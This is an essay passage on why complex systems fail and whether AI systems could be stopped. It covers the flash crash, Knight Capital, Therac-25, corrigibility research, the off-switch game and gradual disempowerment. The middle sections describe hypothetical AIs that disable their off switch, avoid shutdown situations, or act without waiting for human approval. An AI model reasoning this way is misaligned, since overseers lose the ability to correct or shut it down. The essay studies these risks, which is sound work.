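At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange CME halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and then rose. CME Group (2010) says the pause gave traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. The company is praising its own safeguard, but slides from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) also show the rebound starting from the pause. The index had recovered most of the sudden drop by shortly after 3 p.m.

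The fund manager's program kept selling into the rising market until 2.51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Nobody had needed to find it or switch it off, because the pause was enough to interrupt the programs' reactions to one another.

In June 2010 the SEC extended the idea by approving five-minute pauses for individual large-company shares that moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. Exchanges had been able to halt the whole market since the crash of 1987, but the fall in May was not deep enough to trigger that. From 2013, limits on how far a share price could move in a short time replaced the single-share pauses. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of an official advisory committee thought the five-second halt had worked well in May, but warned that it could be too short if major news set off the next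 fall.

In November 2010 the SEC also adopted a rule requiring brokers to install controls against erroneous orders. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how Knight Capital, which accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, broke that rule, with severe results.

Knight's software for sending orders to the exchanges contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and used a counter to determine when to stop. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg. In July 2012 its engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers.

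When the market opened on 1 August, the reused setting activated Power Peg on that server. With no working counter, Power Peg kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million on the shares it had not meant to trade. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and it merged with another company the year after the fault.

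Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw unwanted shares accumulating and could not quickly tell where they came from. The technology team looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they restored the old version of the code, which is the standard remedy that Sachto describes for online services. At Knight the old version was the dangerous one, so removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly made the problem worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too.

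Both failures support Perrow in some respects. In the flash crash, programs following simple rules produced a fall nobody intended. Drum (2010), commenting on the official report, wrote that such events were no longer "happening at human speeds". At Knight, an undeleted function, a relocated counter and a missed server were each harmless until they combined. The people who stepped in did not understand the problem.

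The same two cases also support the offline argument. The flash crash ended within minutes, and Knight itself bore the worst of the losses from its failure. Its trades did move the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10 per cent, so some other investors paid too much or received too little, but the rest of the market went on working. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the failure. Knight's failure therefore hardly counts as a system accident by Perrow's standard, which requires that nobody has done anything seriously wrong.

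Premise 2 still needs rewording, because in markets this fast a machine has to halt trading, using a trigger that someone chose beforehand. CME had set up such a halt. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no automatic control enforced it.

An earlier, smaller error had not protected Knight. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Wildavsky hoped that people would learn from this kind of mistake, but the SEC found that Knight had only taken steps to stop the same problem from recurring.

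### Organisations with few accidents

Some organisations that run complex, tightly coupled systems seem to have avoided accidents for a surprisingly long time, given the view that accidents in such systems are inevitable. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers studied several, including air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers, and called them high-reliability organisations. Their staff had deep technical knowledge, treated small problems as warnings and put safety first. In a crisis, whoever knew most about the problem took over the decisions, and on a carrier even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

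This is also an answer to Perrow's dilemma about control. Williams and Yampolskiy explain that such organisations centralise their goals and culture while leaving decisions to the people on the spot. Everyone is trained to want the same thing, so fewer actions need approval from above.

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and colleagues doubt that these cases refute Perrow, because the organisations ran systems that were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it matters. The researchers who studied aircraft carriers did so in peacetime, when a captain could delay or divert flights. Carrier landings and air traffic control had also changed little over decades, which gave everyone time to learn. A company that releases new software every few weeks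 cannot easily allow that much time.

People can give everyone the authority to stop a system only after making it safe to stop. A sailor on an aircraft carrier can stop a landing without knowing the wider situation, because the surrounding airspace is empty and the aircraft can safely fly on. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may come close to another aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

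The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses involving American nuclear weapons. In one case, during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring error made the alarm sound the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

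Sagan expected high-reliability theory to fit the nuclear forces, since few organisations have better reasons to be careful, but he concluded that Perrow's theory explained their record better. Perrow credits him with adding group interests to the theory. Units in the nuclear forces often failed to learn from accidents, and production pressures and "macho" values took priority over safety. Sagan later argued that backups may do more harm than good.

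No nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years, and Leveson and colleagues think Sagan's near misses could be evidence of either luck or a well-defended system. They complain that each side can fit any outcome to its theory. For example, a plane crash can be counted as support for Perrow, and the falling number of crashes as support for his opponents.

### Leveson's alternative

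Leveson and colleagues first criticize Perrow's definitions. He explains complexity through a long list of features, then places whole industries on his chart, although two plants in the same industry may have very different designs. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred an industry's position partly from its accidents, in which case the chart cannot predict them. Leveson and colleagues add that aircraft have very few accidents for a system in the chart's most dangerous corner, while mining, which Perrow places lower, has always been dangerous.

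A high death total in mines does not contradict Perrow's theory, because the theory concerns one kind of accident and he attributes most mine deaths to ordinary component failures. The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. Perrow cites Wolf and Berniker's study of chemical plants, which measured complexity and coupling and supported the theory, but it covers only one industry.

Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow that backups have limits. Before Challenger's last launch, managers trusted a second rubber seal to hold if the first failed, but the first seal's failure led the second to fail too. Leveson and colleagues deny that these limits make accidents inevitable, because engineers have other ways to make a system safe, many of which simplify it. For example, engineers can replace a poisonous material with a harmless one, or separate two processes that do not need to be connected.

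They also reject the assumption, which they find on both sides of the debate, that accidents begin when something breaks. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed with every part working as specified. Its legs produced a brief, expected signal as they unfolded, and the software treated this signal as a landing and shut down the engines too early. More reliable legs or software would not have helped. They argue that safety is a property of the whole system and has to be designed at that level.

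Engineers start with the losses they want to prevent and identify the conditions, or hazards, that could lead to them. They then change the design so that those hazards cannot arise, or add controls that bring the system back to normal. For a dosing program, the hazard might be a pump that can deliver a lethal amount. A fixed upper limit on the pump would reduce the harm each wrong calculation could do to patients, whatever had caused it.

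Kroll, Smart and colleagues apply this approach to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026). They argue that a high score on a safety test describes a component, and that outcomes in use also depend on the people, data and incentives around it. They also dispute the idea that disasters come from unforeseeable interactions. In many cases someone knew of the danger and the organisation did not act, as with the seals on the space shuttle Challenger or the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s.

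Perrow and Leveson disagree less about remedies than about whether owners will adopt them. Both recommend simpler designs and looser coupling, and Perrow would abandon or scale back only the systems with extensive catastrophic potential. Both recognise that safer designs often cost more or produce less, but Perrow is more pessimistic about whether owners will accept this.

### Inevitable accidents and rare catastrophes

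An accident can be inevitable and still take longer to arrive than anyone need worry about. Suppose that each of 400 plants has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident every year. For a single plant, the chance of at least one accident in 25 years is only about 0.25 per cent. For all 400 together it is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^(400 × 25) ≈ 63 per cent.

The owner of one plant can therefore reasonably feel safe even though trouble is likely somewhere in the country. This assumes the plants fail independently, and a shared fault would change the calculation.

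Even then, few of the resulting accidents become catastrophes, and Perrow explains why. The leak at Bhopal in 1984 killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people because a large quantity of poisonous gas reached a crowded population that had no warning. Perrow reports a US government calculation that American plants had 17 releases with the same catastrophic potential over 20 years. None became another Bhopal, because the other conditions were missing. A chemical plant at Flixborough in England blew up in 1974 on a Saturday, when few people were at work.

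Seventeen releases without a catastrophe are only somewhat reassuring. Even if one in six such releases led to catastrophe, there would be about a 1 in 22 chance of seeing none in 17. Perrow also notes that risky systems have become larger and more numerous, and that more people now live near them.

A system's position on the chart does not indicate how much harm it can do. Leveson and colleagues write that a plant that makes toxic chemicals is inherently more dangerous than one that makes teddy bears, however their production lines are arranged. A complex, tightly coupled AI system could fail faster than anyone could follow and do no more harm than misprint a timetable.

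The arrival of the year 2000 tested how far failures spread between systems. Many older computers stored years as two digits, and people feared that they would fail together at midnight on 31 December 1999. Engineers had repaired many of them in advance. Some still failed, including cash machines and systems at power plants, but the failures remained isolated. Perrow took this as evidence that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought. He concluded that his theory fits single systems, such as a reactor or an aircraft, better than it fits the looser connections between systems, where people can often find another way to get things done.

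## The view that highly capable AI systems could not simply be switched off

Some writers expect that a highly capable AI system, unlike a reactor, could take its operators' plans into account and work around them to avoid being shut down. If it did, premise 7 of the offline argument, that nothing works against the stopping, would fail. The operators at Three Mile Island misread their reactor, but it was not working to keep itself running. Other writers think people might come to need the system too much to stop it, or might never reach a moment when stopping it seemed called for. All three ideas are expressed as the claim that nobody could "just turn it off", but they rest on different assumptions, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

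### Turing and Wiener on interruption

Alan Turing said in a BBC radio talk on 15 May 1951, "Can Digital Computers Think?", that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. He added that even if people kept it subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the passage as an early warning about controlling such machines. But Turing allowed that turning off the power might work, and much of his point was about human pride.

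Turing sounded less confident in another talk from about the same time. He argued that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so people should expect them "to take control" at some stage. *Irony with a Point*, which quotes this passage, notes that he was thinking of intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, so he may not have meant it as a serious forecast.

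Turing's reply to Ada Lovelace in the same broadcast is less famous but more relevant here. Lovelace had written in the nineteenth century that a computing machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. According to Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, Turing answered that the machine does what people order, but they may not know what the consequences of their orders will be.

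The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that even if people could eventually understand everything a machine did, they might not do so until it had finished, when their criticism would be too late to be useful. Programs that learned to play checkers (draughts) could already beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

A working off switch is not enough, because the operator also needs to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signals from them about his position. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner might go bankrupt with a stock of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This could happen even if the factory did not run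 especially fast, because the owner would learn of the problem too late.

Wiener therefore rejects premise 1, that someone notices the failure in time. His argument does not require the machine to resist. He concluded that if a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody can intervene, people had better be quite sure beforehand that they have given it the purpose they really want. This is anticipation in Wildavsky's sense. In his most serious example, which resembles Bundy's, Wiener thought it likely that learning machines would one day help decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. They could not learn this from real wars, because humanity would probably be wiped out before they had enough experience. They would have to learn from war games, and if the rules of the game did not match what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points even though the nation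 was destroyed.

### Self-preservation as a means to other goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine would have a reason to protect itself even if nobody had programmed it to, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Stuart Russell, the AI researcher who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, gives the example of a robot sent out for coffee, which can't fetch it if it has been switched off.

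Suppose a robot is sent to fetch coffee, its program scores each plan only by the probability that the coffee arrives, and there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way. If nothing else can go wrong, the ordinary plan scores 95 per cent and a plan that begins by disabling the switch scores 100 per cent. The program picks the second plan, although it contains no instruction to survive. Its designer could deduct points for touching the switch, but would then have to think of every other plan that prevents shutdown, such as taking a route on which nobody can reach the robot.

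The conclusion holds only for systems that plan ahead, have a model of the world that includes the possibility of a shutdown, and can take some action that makes a shutdown less likely. Deep Blue planned ahead superbly, but its model contained only a chessboard. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise stress that continued operation can be useful to a system with other goals, but that this does not mean every capable AI must resist intervention. The AI agent incidents of 2026, discussed in a later section, help to settle whether present systems ever do so.

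Where the conditions hold, the argument contradicts premise 7. It may also undermine premise 1, because nobody has a reason to switch off a system that hides a fault.

### Attempts to design a system that accepts shutdown

Nate Soares and colleagues formalized the problem in 2015. They called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with people's attempts to correct it, and they looked for a goal that would make an agent behave this way. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists their requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, should not prevent or cause the button press, and should ensure that any agents it creates are also corrigible. Otherwise it should pursue its ordinary goal.

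An agent that gets too little reward for being shut down has a reason to guard its shutdown button. A designer who raises the reward to fix this could easily overcorrect, giving the agent a reason to press the button itself or frighten somebody into pressing it. This is why a further requirement is that the agent must not cause the button to be pressed.

One proposed solution, called utility indifference, aims to give the agent no reason to resist or seek shutdown. When someone shuts the agent down, it receives as much reward as it would have expected from carrying on. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows how a simple version can fail. If the designer calculates the compensation only once the agent has reached a situation in which someone may press the shutdown button, the agent can still gain by avoiding such situations. It may also gain by turning itself into an agent with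 no button.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reports that Soares and colleagues proved that the designs they had considered failed the requirement about new agents, and concluded that the problem remained wide open. Indifference is also a weak form of safety, because an agent with nothing to lose from a shutdown has no reason to protect the switch and might disable it for a trivial gain, such as saving a little battery power.

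The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes another approach, which uses agents that behave as if a shutdown were certain not to happen. These agents do not plan against a shutdown because they never take it into account. Q-learning, a standard method by which programs learn from rewards, has this property because it values each action on the assumption that the program will always choose optimally afterwards.

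A later paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), redefines the problem to require only that the agent behave well towards shutdown requests in specified circumstances, since people may want different behaviour in different circumstances. It also drops the ban on the agent causing a shutdown, because an agent helps people if it urges them to stop it when its own actions would lead to a catastrophe.

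### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to give the machine an incentive to leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot is considering an action but is uncertain of its value to a human. The robot can act immediately without consulting the human, or switch itself off, which has a value of zero. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

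Suppose the robot calculates that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the robot waits and the human knows the true value, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot does best by leaving the decision to her.

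Now suppose the robot gives its action a 0.95 probability of being good and a 0.05 probability of being bad, and the human makes the wrong decision one time in ten. Acting at once is worth 8.5. If the robot waits, the human allows a good action nine times in ten and a bad one once in ten, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 20 = 8.45. The robot therefore does slightly better by acting without waiting for her decision.

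| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Act at once | Switch itself off | Wait for a perfectly informed human | Wait for a human who errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 95 per cent | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.45 |

The less certain robot would keep waiting for a human who erred up to 43 per cent of the time, but the more certain one would stop waiting if she erred more than about 9.5 per cent of the time.

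Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the robot's incentive to wait as

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where U is the value of the action, E is the robot's expectation, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of that value. In the two cases above, Δ is 6 and −0.05. They prove that Δ is never negative if the human always decides correctly, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

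For a fallible human they assume that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and that she errs mostly when little is at stake. The incentive then becomes

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is the rate at which she becomes more willing to allow an action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is the robot's expected loss if something unrelated to the action's merits, such as lightning, cut its power. The other term is what the robot gains from her judgement, which grows with its uncertainty. A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing from her judgement, so it treats being switched off by her much as it would treat a power cut caused by lightning.

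A robot with no idea what people want is useless to them, so designers cannot solve the problem by making every robot as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that usefulness fell more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from, which suggests that deference will make robots even less useful in complicated work.

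Overconfidence is worse. If the robot in the second case is wrong about its own knowledge, and the action is good only 60 per cent of the time, it will still act without waiting for the fallible human, because it calculates an expected value of 8.5. The true expected value of acting is −2, while waiting for her would have been worth 4.6.

### What the game assumes

The robot in the off-switch game is trying to benefit the human but is unsure how, whereas Russell's coffee robot is trying to deliver coffee and has no uncertainty that the human could resolve. The game explains why a robot with the right aim would accept correction, but not how to give a robot that aim. *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that getting a machine to pursue a person's interests is a difficult open problem, and offers a method meant to work with any goal.

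The human has to be able to judge the action. The robot honestly reports what it proposes and does only that, and nothing is lost by waiting. None of these assumptions fits Wiener's fast machine, which would have finished acting before she had read the proposal. The game also consists of a single decision, and the human is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, look up what it needed to know, and then decide whether to stop.

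They also do not think that a machine should always obey. Their example is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But a highly capable system might place adults in the same category as the toddler, and by its own calculation it might sometimes be right.

*Corrigibility Transformation* summarises the work of Carey and Everitt (2023), who say a system should shut down on request, keep people well enough informed to make the request when it would help, and ensure that the shutdown does no harm. These requirements correspond closely to premises 7, 1 and 3. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* reports a similar point from Arnold and Scheutz, who want continuous testing because even the best shutdown mechanism cannot prevent harm that occurs before anyone thinks of using it.

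In the model, resistance to being switched off seems plausible but not inevitable. Whether premise 7 holds depends on what the machine pursues, how sure it is, and how reliable it considers the person at the switch. Designers can influence all three factors but cannot yet guarantee them.

### Machines without a will to live

Many AI researchers find the discussion misguided. Scott Fahlman argued in the Metafact poll, which MacDonald reprints, that humans evolved as social animals with instincts for self-preservation and, in some cases, for dominating others. He said AI systems will not inherently have such instincts, because no evolutionary pressure will produce them and people will try to stop them from emerging. He was writing about systems that mainly recognised patterns, and did not expect a takeover to become possible within the next couple of decades.

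LeCun, who later compared AI safety to the turbojet, wrote in a 2016 Facebook post that a robot takeover of the world would require many stupid engineering mistakes, like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. He added, in a passage he marked as not really serious, that people could always build a specialised AI to destroy a malevolent general one.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, argues that such fears confuse intelligence with motivation. In his view, human reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals because natural selection is competitive, but intelligence itself does not require such goals.

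LeCun's point about instinct is a strong reply to science fiction but a weak one to Omohundro, whose argument doesn't assume that machines have instincts. The coffee robot has no will to live, but it disables its off switch because doing so makes the coffee more likely to arrive. Luke Muehlhauser, who had previously run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, makes this objection in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016). He said he knew of nobody who was worried about malevolent machines, and that the worry was about steps that would serve many different goals and happen to harm people. He agreed with LeCun that any danger was probably decades away.

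Fahlman's remark about human effort is harder to dismiss. Developers choose what to reward, and a company gains nothing from a product that fights its owner. But they also reward systems for finishing difficult tasks despite obstacles, and a system working on a task can treat a shutdown as another obstacle. The fact that machines did not evolve doesn't settle whether training removes this resistance or only makes it rarer.

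Pinker responds separately to the fear that a machine will carry out a badly worded goal to the letter. He thinks this would require people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe untested. The machine would also have to be brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand an instruction. His point about testing is the same as LeCun's and has the same weakness, which is that a system may behave differently during tests. His point about stupidity doesn't address the fear, because a machine can understand what people meant and still judge its plans by a different standard.

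### Control that does not rest on one switch

Pinker also doubts that a machine with a will to power could do much with it. It would need faster processors, electricity and robots, and without human cooperation it would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". Narayanan and Kapoor make a more developed version of this argument in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They distinguish capability, which they expect to keep increasing without limit, from power, the ability to change one's environment, and argue that a loss of control requires AI systems to gain both. They would concentrate on keeping power from these systems, whereas people who worry about superintelligence, they say, assume that capable systems will inevitably acquire it and so concentrate on giving them good aims.

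On this view, the off switch is one control among many, and organisations operate most of them. An AI that disabled its off switch would still need its operator's servers, passwords and bank account. A firm can audit a system before and during its use, monitor it for unexpected behaviour, and have simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee a more capable one. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI and specifying its tasks, mainly because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be profitable.

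They also answer Wiener, arguing that few real tasks demand superhuman speed and that, for those that do, engineers build narrow automatic tools while people keep control of the whole system. Their example is nuclear reactor control. Three Mile Island supports their point about automatic tools but not the one about human control, since the automatic shutdown worked and the operators' decisions then made the accident worse.

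Their confidence also rests on the claim that AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people with AI to help them. They say that control becomes much easier if this is right, especially if fears about superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. An AI that could persuade its operators to grant it access would not have to overcome the organisation's controls. Sienicki and Sienicki compare AI's capabilities with society's capacity to control it, and warn against reading too much into a widening gap, because the safeguards may still have an adequate margin.

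Narayanan and Kapoor establish that resistance by a machine would not be enough to defeat premise 7, because the machine would also have to overcome the organisation around it. Their argument assumes that the organisation wants to stop the machine.

### Dependence

Pinker argues that a machine would be a powerless brain in a vat unless people worked to give it control of vast portions of the engineered world, which he thinks is absurd. The dependence argument is that people will hand over this control gradually, for good reasons, and then find that taking it back would do too much harm.

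Wiener wrote in 1960 that people want a machine to be both intelligent, so that it can help them, and subservient, but he thought nobody could have both in full. He compared the machine to a clever Greek slave with a less intelligent Roman master. The slave must often have governed his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes. Even if the slave never rebels, the master becomes unable to manage without him.

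The invented example of the 500 clinics shows how stopping a faulty program can become more harmful over time. The fault caused 50 wrong doses a day and stopping the program caused 500 in total, so stopping was worthwhile only if the fault would otherwise have run for more than ten days. Suppose that a few years later hardly anyone remembers how to work out doses by hand, and each clinic would make ten extra mistakes instead of one. Stopping would then cause 5,000 wrong doses and be worthwhile only if the fault would otherwise run for more than 100 days. If the supplier promises a repair within a month, a conscientious manager will leave the faulty program running.

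The off-switch game gives the same result with a perfectly obedient robot. The game assigns switching off a value of zero, but this is only a reference point. If people have come to rely on the robot so much that stopping it would have a value of −25, a well-informed human will allow even the harmful action, valued at −20, although the robot waits for her decision and the switch works.

When people depend on a system, the stopped state is therefore no longer safe (premise 3), so no one is willing to stop the system (premise 2). This can happen without advanced AI, hidden motives or a mistake by the person in charge. People can also be unwilling to stop a system long before they really depend on it. Waymo, for example, declined to suspend its cars in Austin during school-bus hours, although the city could easily have managed without them.

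But dependence alone only prolongs a failure. The clinics' program goes on doing harm at the same rate. A catastrophe would need a fault that was severe from the start, or one that grew while people hesitated. Organisations can also limit dependence by training staff to work by hand and keeping a second supplier. These precautions cost money every year and look wasteful until they are needed, so owners may well neglect them, for the reasons that made Perrow pessimistic about safer designs.

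### Harm with no moment to stop

An off switch is useful only if someone has a reason to press it at a particular time. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future without such a moment arriving. In their account, economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If AI systems came to do most of the work, that reason would weaken, and people would have less power to influence institutions through strikes, boycotts and votes.

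Each step toward relying on AI would make sense to whoever took it. A firm replaces staff with AI because its competitors have done so, and a ministry lets AI draft its rules because the drafts are better. People with less economic influence also have less say over laws, so losing influence in one area makes it harder to defend in another. This could happen even if every system works as its owner intended and none resists being switched off.

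The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A decisive risk is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms, including manipulation, insecure computer systems and economic disruption, which interact and weaken a society's ability to recover. Eventually, a shock that the society would once have survived causes a collapse. Someone watching only for decisive risks could miss an accumulative one until very late.

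If these arguments are right, premise 1 is false because no single failure stands out. Premise 2 would rarely apply, since stopping any one system would change almost nothing and nobody has the authority to stop them all. In the final stage, premise 5 would also fail. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating decisions to AI is not by itself the permanent loss of influence that they class as existential. People may still have the right to overrule the systems, alternatives to replace them with, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

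Slow harm can be easier to correct than fast harm because people have years to study it. Governments eventually banned leaded petrol, for example. They could do so because the public and its doctors still had influence over them, and Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss of that influence. Their argument is hard to test because a society in the early stages of disempowerment would look much like one that was only getting richer.

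Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast of slow adoption partly on the history of electricity. Factory productivity rose little for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Slow adoption weakens the case for a sudden takeover and gives regulators time to deal with faults they can see. But it does not rule out gradual disempowerment, which could proceed at the same pace. Their prediction that most people will end up supervising AI and telling it what to do is a better answer to that concern. If they are right, firms and governments will still need people, and the process that Kulveit and colleagues fear will not go far. It could still go far if the supervision becomes a formality or AI takes that over too.

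## Whether failures are noticed and acted on in time

Recognising a fault (premise 1) and deciding to act on it (premise 2) can both take a long time, even when a machine injures people severely and nothing conceals the fault. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a cancer-treatment machine, gave six patients massive radiation overdoses. About ten months passed between the first injury and the discovery of a cause, and another ten before regulators told hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment.

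### The Therac-25 overdoses

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits, letters and government files. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no authority ever officially investigated the accidents, so parts of the account remain uncertain.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, designed the Therac-25 to treat tumours in two ways. For shallow tissue, the machine aimed a beam of electrons at the patient, and magnets spread the beam to a safe strength. For deeper tissue, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a target that produced X-rays, and a filter absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into place. The main danger was that the stronger beam would come on without the target and filter in front of it.

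An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against radiation overdoses. The manufacturer, AECL, left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software written by one programmer. AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 excluded programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

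Hospitals installed eleven of the machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads.

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 rads | Lost a breast and the use of one arm |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 rads | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November |
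| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Skin ulcer and dead tissue; recovered after surgery with minor disability |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 rads | Paralysis; died of complications five months later |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 rads in a later test | Brain injury; died after three weeks |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 rads | Died in April of complications related to the overdose |

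In Tyler, an operator typed "x" for X-rays, saw her mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set the magnets that steer its beam. The program should have checked for corrections throughout that time, but a coding error made it stop checking after the first magnet. If an operator finished a correction within those eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position but the beam kept its X-ray settings. Only fast typists could trigger the fault, so it appeared as staff gained experience.

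The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a dose far below the prescription. The software classed the problem as minor, so the operator could resume treatment by pressing one key. She pressed it, as she had after many harmless interruptions. The patient was getting up to fetch help, but she could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

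AECL's engineers tested the Tyler machine for a day and could not reproduce the fault. The hospital began using it again on 7 April, and four days later the same operator made the same correction with another patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then took the machine out of service and worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL reproduced it only after he told its engineers that they had to type fast.

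AECL had heard about possible overdoses long before this. When the physicist at Marietta asked in June 1985 whether the beam could reach a patient without being spread, its engineers said this was impossible. In February 1986 the company wrote to the Yakima hospital that the patient's injury "could not have been produced by any malfunction of the Therac-25", and that there had apparently been no similar cases. It gave Tyler a similar assurance in March, although it had sent an engineer to Hamilton the previous July to investigate a radiation injury.

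AECL's first repair made the fault harder to recognise. After the Hamilton overdose, the company suspected a small switch that reported the turntable's position, though its tests were inconclusive. It redesigned the switch arrangement and told hospitals that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn that December, the staff considered whether chemotherapy had caused it and X-rayed her heating pad. They ruled out the machine partly because of AECL's claim. Leveson and Turner think software probably caused the Hamilton overdose too.

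The Therac-25 also stayed in use after the editing error was found. On 15 April 1986 AECL told hospitals to remove the cap of the up-arrow key and disable the contacts beneath it, so that nobody could make quick corrections. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective on 2 May and complained that AECL's letter did not describe the hazard or convey its urgency. Hospitals kept treating patients with it while the FDA and AECL exchanged repair plans for the rest of the year.

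The overdose of January 1987 had a different cause. While an operator prepared a treatment, the program repeatedly added one to a variable that could hold no number above 255. On every 256th pass the variable returned to zero, which was the signal to skip the turntable check. The operator at Yakima pressed a button at one of those moments. According to an AECL manager, the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented this overdose as well, but nobody had yet installed them.

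On 10 February 1987 the FDA told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine use, and Canadian regulators did the same. The restriction lasted until August. AECL's repairs now included an independent sensor for the turntable, which a consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended in September 1985.

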